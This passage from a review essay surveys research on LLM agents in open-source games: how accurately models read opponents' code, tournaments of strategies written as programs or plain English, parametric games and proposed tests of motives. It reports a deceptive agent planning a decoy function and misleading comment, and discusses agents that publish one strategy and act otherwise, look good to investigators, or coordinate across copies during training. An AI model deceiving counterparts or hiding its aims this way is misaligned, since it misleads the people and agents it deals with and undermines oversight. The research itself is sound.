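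A program's name can reveal its strategy, so they also used two altered versions of the code. One removed the comments and gave the classes (a program's main building blocks) meaningless names. The other also replaced the remaining names with random strings. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the models, all of which reasoned before answering.

| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
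|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

Scrambling the names in the code made little difference to most models, so they must have been following its logic. Reasoning before answering made more difference. Mistral Small got only 40.2% right on the original code when it had to answer at once. Models also made more mistakes about programs that randomise.

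An accuracy of 88% could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose two players each submit a program that cooperates if it judges the other to be a conditional cooperator, and each judgement is right 88% of the time. With the payoffs used here, each player averages 3 × 0.88 − 0.88 = 1.76. A player who submits a defector gets 3 whenever the other program misjudges it, which averages 0.36 if that happens 12% of the time. A player would gain by switching to a defector only if it passed as a cooperator more than 59% of the time. However, nobody wrote the library's programs to mislead a reader, so the test doesn't measure how often a defector written to look like a cooperator would succeed.

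### Programs that language models write

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's main experiment, copies of Kimi K2 were told to maximise their score, cooperate or deceive, and wrote programs to play for them. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds. Before a match, each model described its strategy in words and then turned the description into code. The model could see the code its opponent had used in the previous match, and its program could read the opponent's current code during play.

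The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid that contains a red coin and a blue coin. Each player owns one colour. Collecting any coin earns 1 point, but taking the other player's coin also makes that player lose 2 points. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

All three types generally did best against cooperative models. The other two types exploited the cooperative models to some extent, but the deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents. Programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, but the models usually still reacted to their opponent's previous program. GPT-4o, which classified the strategies, found no such reaction in only 9.9% of cases after the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many ended up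 as versions of tit-for-tat.

One deceptive model's program for the Coin Game shows how an agent can hide its motive. The model noticed that its opponent always walked towards a coin by a fixed rule, so its program predicted where the opponent would go after each move it could make, then chose the move that gave it the biggest immediate lead. The model's written plan also included a decoy function that looked like a simple rule and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule.

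The finished program contains neither the decoy nor the comment, and anyone who can read Python can see the calculation. The opponent could therefore have learned the program's whole policy from its code. It could not have learned that the model had meant to mislead, because only the plan showed that and the opponents never saw each other's plans. The program was also written to get ahead of the opponent, although the model's instructions were to maximise its own score.

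Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate how a population would change if more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the models that simply maximised their score took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive models could take over, depending on the starting mixture. Visible code therefore did not guarantee cooperation. It may not have caused the cooperation that did occur, since tit-for-tat works in repeated games without anyone reading code, and the experiment had no hidden-code version for comparison.

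A smaller experiment gives better evidence that reading code can help. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, but the two instances writing for each match couldn't coordinate. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. Models can evidently write programs that recognise each other using a looser test than CliqueBot's, which defects against anything but an exact copy of itself. But the researchers instructed the models to look for similarity, so the result doesn't show that models would do this without being told to.

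The models in these experiments responded to predicted actions, to conditional policies and, in the last case, to the text itself. They could not respond to motives, because no model learned what its opponent's instructions were.

### Strategies in plain language

Strategies can be written in ordinary English as well as in code. In November 2025, the forum post *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* invited people to submit strategies as short English texts. A commenter predicted that entrants would end up competing to write texts that manipulate the language model interpreting them. The organiser replied that a manual check would remove clear attempts to do this, and that programs able to analyse other complex programs had proved too difficult to write.

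*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports a tournament of nine entries. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or takes everything. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both strategies and works out what the dictator's strategy requires. Every entry plays both roles against every entry, including itself.

An amount *v* is worth ln(1 + *v*) to the player who gets it, so each extra unit is worth less to a player who already has many. Sharing is worth 3.43 to each player. Taking is worth 4.11 to the dictator and nothing to the recipient. The players then swap roles for a second round. Over the two rounds, each player gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one takes, that player gets 7.55 and the other gets 3.43. The two rounds together are therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma.

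| Entry | Rule when it is the dictator | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with anyone who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Take from selfish strategies and from those that are generous to selfish ones | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with strategies that have similar norms of reciprocity | 56.3 |
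| Anti-exploiter | Share with players who aim for some kind of cooperation | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Share with strategies whose copies would share with each other | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Share with strategies whose decisions depend on the recipient in a complicated way | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

A dictator who shares gives up only 0.68, while the recipient gains 3.43, so an entry's score depended mainly on how many others shared with it. Only Generous shared with Selfish. Six of the nine entries were weakly dominated, meaning some other entry did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The exceptions were Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry.

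Strategies that support cooperation can still conflict. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards selfish players. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. The two therefore took from each other, even though both would punish Selfish and share with Mirror.

### Entries that judged aims and principles

Anti-exploiter came closest to judging motives. Its criteria are whether the other strategy is meant to share with more than copies of itself, and whether it could be described as kind, cooperative or generous. Universalizability evaluates the principle behind a strategy by considering what would happen if everyone followed it, and Intelligence evaluates how a strategy reaches its decisions. None of the three finished in the top four, and all were weakly dominated.

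Mirror scored 3.43 points more than either Anti-exploiter or Universalizability, even though all three made the same decisions as dictators, sharing with everyone except Selfish. The difference arose because Cooperation coalition shared with Mirror and took from the other two. If Cooperation coalition had taken from Mirror, Mirror would have taken in return. Anti-exploiter and Universalizability considered whether Cooperation coalition was cooperative in general, but not how it would treat them in particular, so they shared with it even though it took from them.

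The gap also depends on the interpreter. Glass had two other models repeat all 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original model on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78. One disagreement was over whether Cooperation coalition should punish Anti-exploiter and Universalizability. If it had shared with them, those two would have tied with Mirror for first place.

Intelligence lost more. It gained 0.68 by taking from Generous, whose rule ignores the recipient. But Chivalry took from Intelligence in response, and Cooperation coalition also took from it.

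Glass also calculated which strategies would become common in a population if authors strongly favoured those that earn more. From about 80% of 2,000 random starting points, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each ended up with a third of the population, and the entries that judged aims or principles almost vanished. From the other 20%, Cooperation coalition almost died out, while Anti-exploiter and Universalizability survived with about 17% each, alongside Mirror, Chivalry and Generous. Strategies that judge others by their general aims can therefore survive if hardly anyone exploits them.

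Purpose also mattered when Mirror met its own copy. Each shares if the other would, so it is equally consistent for both to share or for both to take. FairBot resolves a similar circularity using Löb's theorem. Here the interpreter decided that both would share, using something like a motive to settle what the rule meant. Glass defends this as the author's likely intention, since people who write reciprocal strategies usually want them to start out friendly.

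Most entries responded to conditional policies. Even Anti-exploiter saw only a stated rule, and no entry in this game can state a false rule, because the interpreter carries out whatever the text says. An entry that claimed to be kind but gave instructions to take would have revealed its intent. Outside the game, as Glass points out, one would have to investigate the system, which may be adjusting its behaviour to look good to the investigator.

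### Players that read each other's parameters

Neural networks depend on parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and not on rules that anyone wrote. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study players who respond to each other's parameters. In their simplest model, each player chooses one number between −5 and 5, and then cooperates with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = own number + *γ* × other player's number.

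The coupling, *γ*, measures how strongly each player responds to the other's number. When *γ* is 0, the players ignore each other. Both players learn by repeatedly adjusting their number in whichever direction raises their own payoff.

If both numbers start near 0, each player cooperates about half the time. With the payoffs used here, the effect of raising a player's own number is easy to work out.

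- The player becomes more likely to cooperate, and loses 1 for each unit of added probability.
- The other player's probability of cooperating rises *γ* times as fast, and each unit of that is worth 3 to the first player.
- Raising the number therefore pays if 3*γ* is greater than 1, or *γ* > 1/3.

For other symmetric games with two actions, let *R* be the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for exploiting the other player and *S* for being exploited. As long as the bottom line is positive, the threshold is

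*γ*\* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*).

With the payoffs Todorov and colleagues used (5, 3, 1 and 0), the threshold is 3/7. In their simulations, the players switched from learning defection to learning cooperation very close to this value.

However, players can learn to cooperate without reaching an equilibrium. Suppose both players' numbers are 5 and *γ* is 0.7. If one player drops to −5, that player cooperates 18% of the time, while the other still cooperates 82% of the time. The player who dropped averages 2.27, which is better than 2. If *γ* is 1.5, the other player cooperates only 8% of the time after the same drop, and the player who dropped averages −0.70. Todorov and colleagues confirmed that, with their payoffs, full cooperation is an equilibrium when *γ* is 1.5 but not when it is 0.7.

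They also ran a version with small neural networks, in which training could also adjust the coupling. Players that started with a coupling of 1.5 learned to cooperate, but those that started with none did not reliably do so. Being responsive to others benefits a player only if the others are responsive too, a difficulty that Gauthier's first constrained maximizer also faced.

Each player responds to a number that partly determines the other's policy, but the model doesn't represent why a player has that number. In the version with a fixed coupling, the modellers also decide how responsive the players are, so a player can't choose to ignore the opponent's number.

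### Reading another agent's reasoning

Kundu and colleagues came closer to letting agents see each other's reasons. Besides giving models similarity scores, the researchers let the models judge similarity themselves by reading each other's answers to test questions and the reasoning behind those answers. The models consistently rated each other as very similar, and they cooperated more consistently than when the researchers calculated the scores.

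The models mainly used the reasoning to estimate whether the other player would make the same choice, so they too were responding to predicted actions. Their own reasons were mostly self-interested. The researchers had another model classify the models' reasoning in the experiments with supplied scores. By that classification, concern for one's own payoff was important for every model at every level of similarity, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent.

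### What a test of motives would need

None of these studies shows whether agents would respond to another agent's motive if they could see it. Perrault and Wilder explain that testing competing explanations requires situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour. To test whether an agent responds to motives, researchers would therefore have to change the other agent's motive while keeping its conduct the same.

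Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's set-up could be adapted for this. The researchers would give two models different aims, one cooperative and one deceptive, and have both submit the same program. A third model would read the program, learn its author's real aim, and then choose how to play. The test would need three versions:

- In one, the program is final and the players never meet again. The aim then gives no further information about what the other player will do.
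- In another, the author can rewrite the program after the match. The aim is then useful for prediction.
- In a third, the reader learns some fact about the author that has no bearing on the game.

If the reader responds to the aim only when the author can rewrite the program, it is using motives to predict behavior. If it responds even when the program can't be changed, it seems to care about motives for their own sake, like the players in Rabin's model. The third version is there because some models in Kundu and colleagues' experiments cooperated more after seeing a high score that came from coin tosses or die rolls. A model might react to the word "deceptive" in the same way, without considering what it implies.

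Researchers who let one agent read another's strategy should judge the result by how the reader plays, not by how it explains its play. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examined a model's internal states during a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that its written reasoning described only part of what shaped its decisions. The model also rarely revised its view of the game once it had formed one, so a reader should learn the aim of the strategy's author before play begins.

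### Staged games and deployed agents

All these games have simple rules and known payoffs, and most have only two players. Agents that handle people's money or negotiate for companies face much messier situations. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate in two other games, about sharing a network's capacity and about competing firms, but the results depended on the prompt, the context and the model. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, cooperation based on similarity became very difficult with more than two players.

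This is a good reason not to read the percentages as forecasts, but a weaker reason to dismiss the problems seen in the games. If players can fail to discover mutual responsiveness when each has only a few numbers to adjust, there is little reason to assume that larger systems will discover it by themselves. Errors in reading code are more likely to decrease, since the models Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested date from 2025 or earlier.

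Agents have also cooperated outside such games. Perrault and Wilder discuss incidents in which OpenAI models worked together during training runs, often in ways that didn't maximize an individual copy's chance of completing its own task. The public evidence doesn't establish whether the copies valued each other's success or helped because they had the same goals. Only copies that value each other's success can be expected to keep helping when their interests conflict.

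In the games, the text or number that players inspect also determines the action. This is their biggest difference from most deployed agents, since an agent built on a neural network can publish a strategy and then do something else. The agent could rule this out for a particular decision by handing it to a program that both sides can read and neither can change, as the models did when they wrote programs to play for them. Its motives would still matter for whatever the program doesn't cover.
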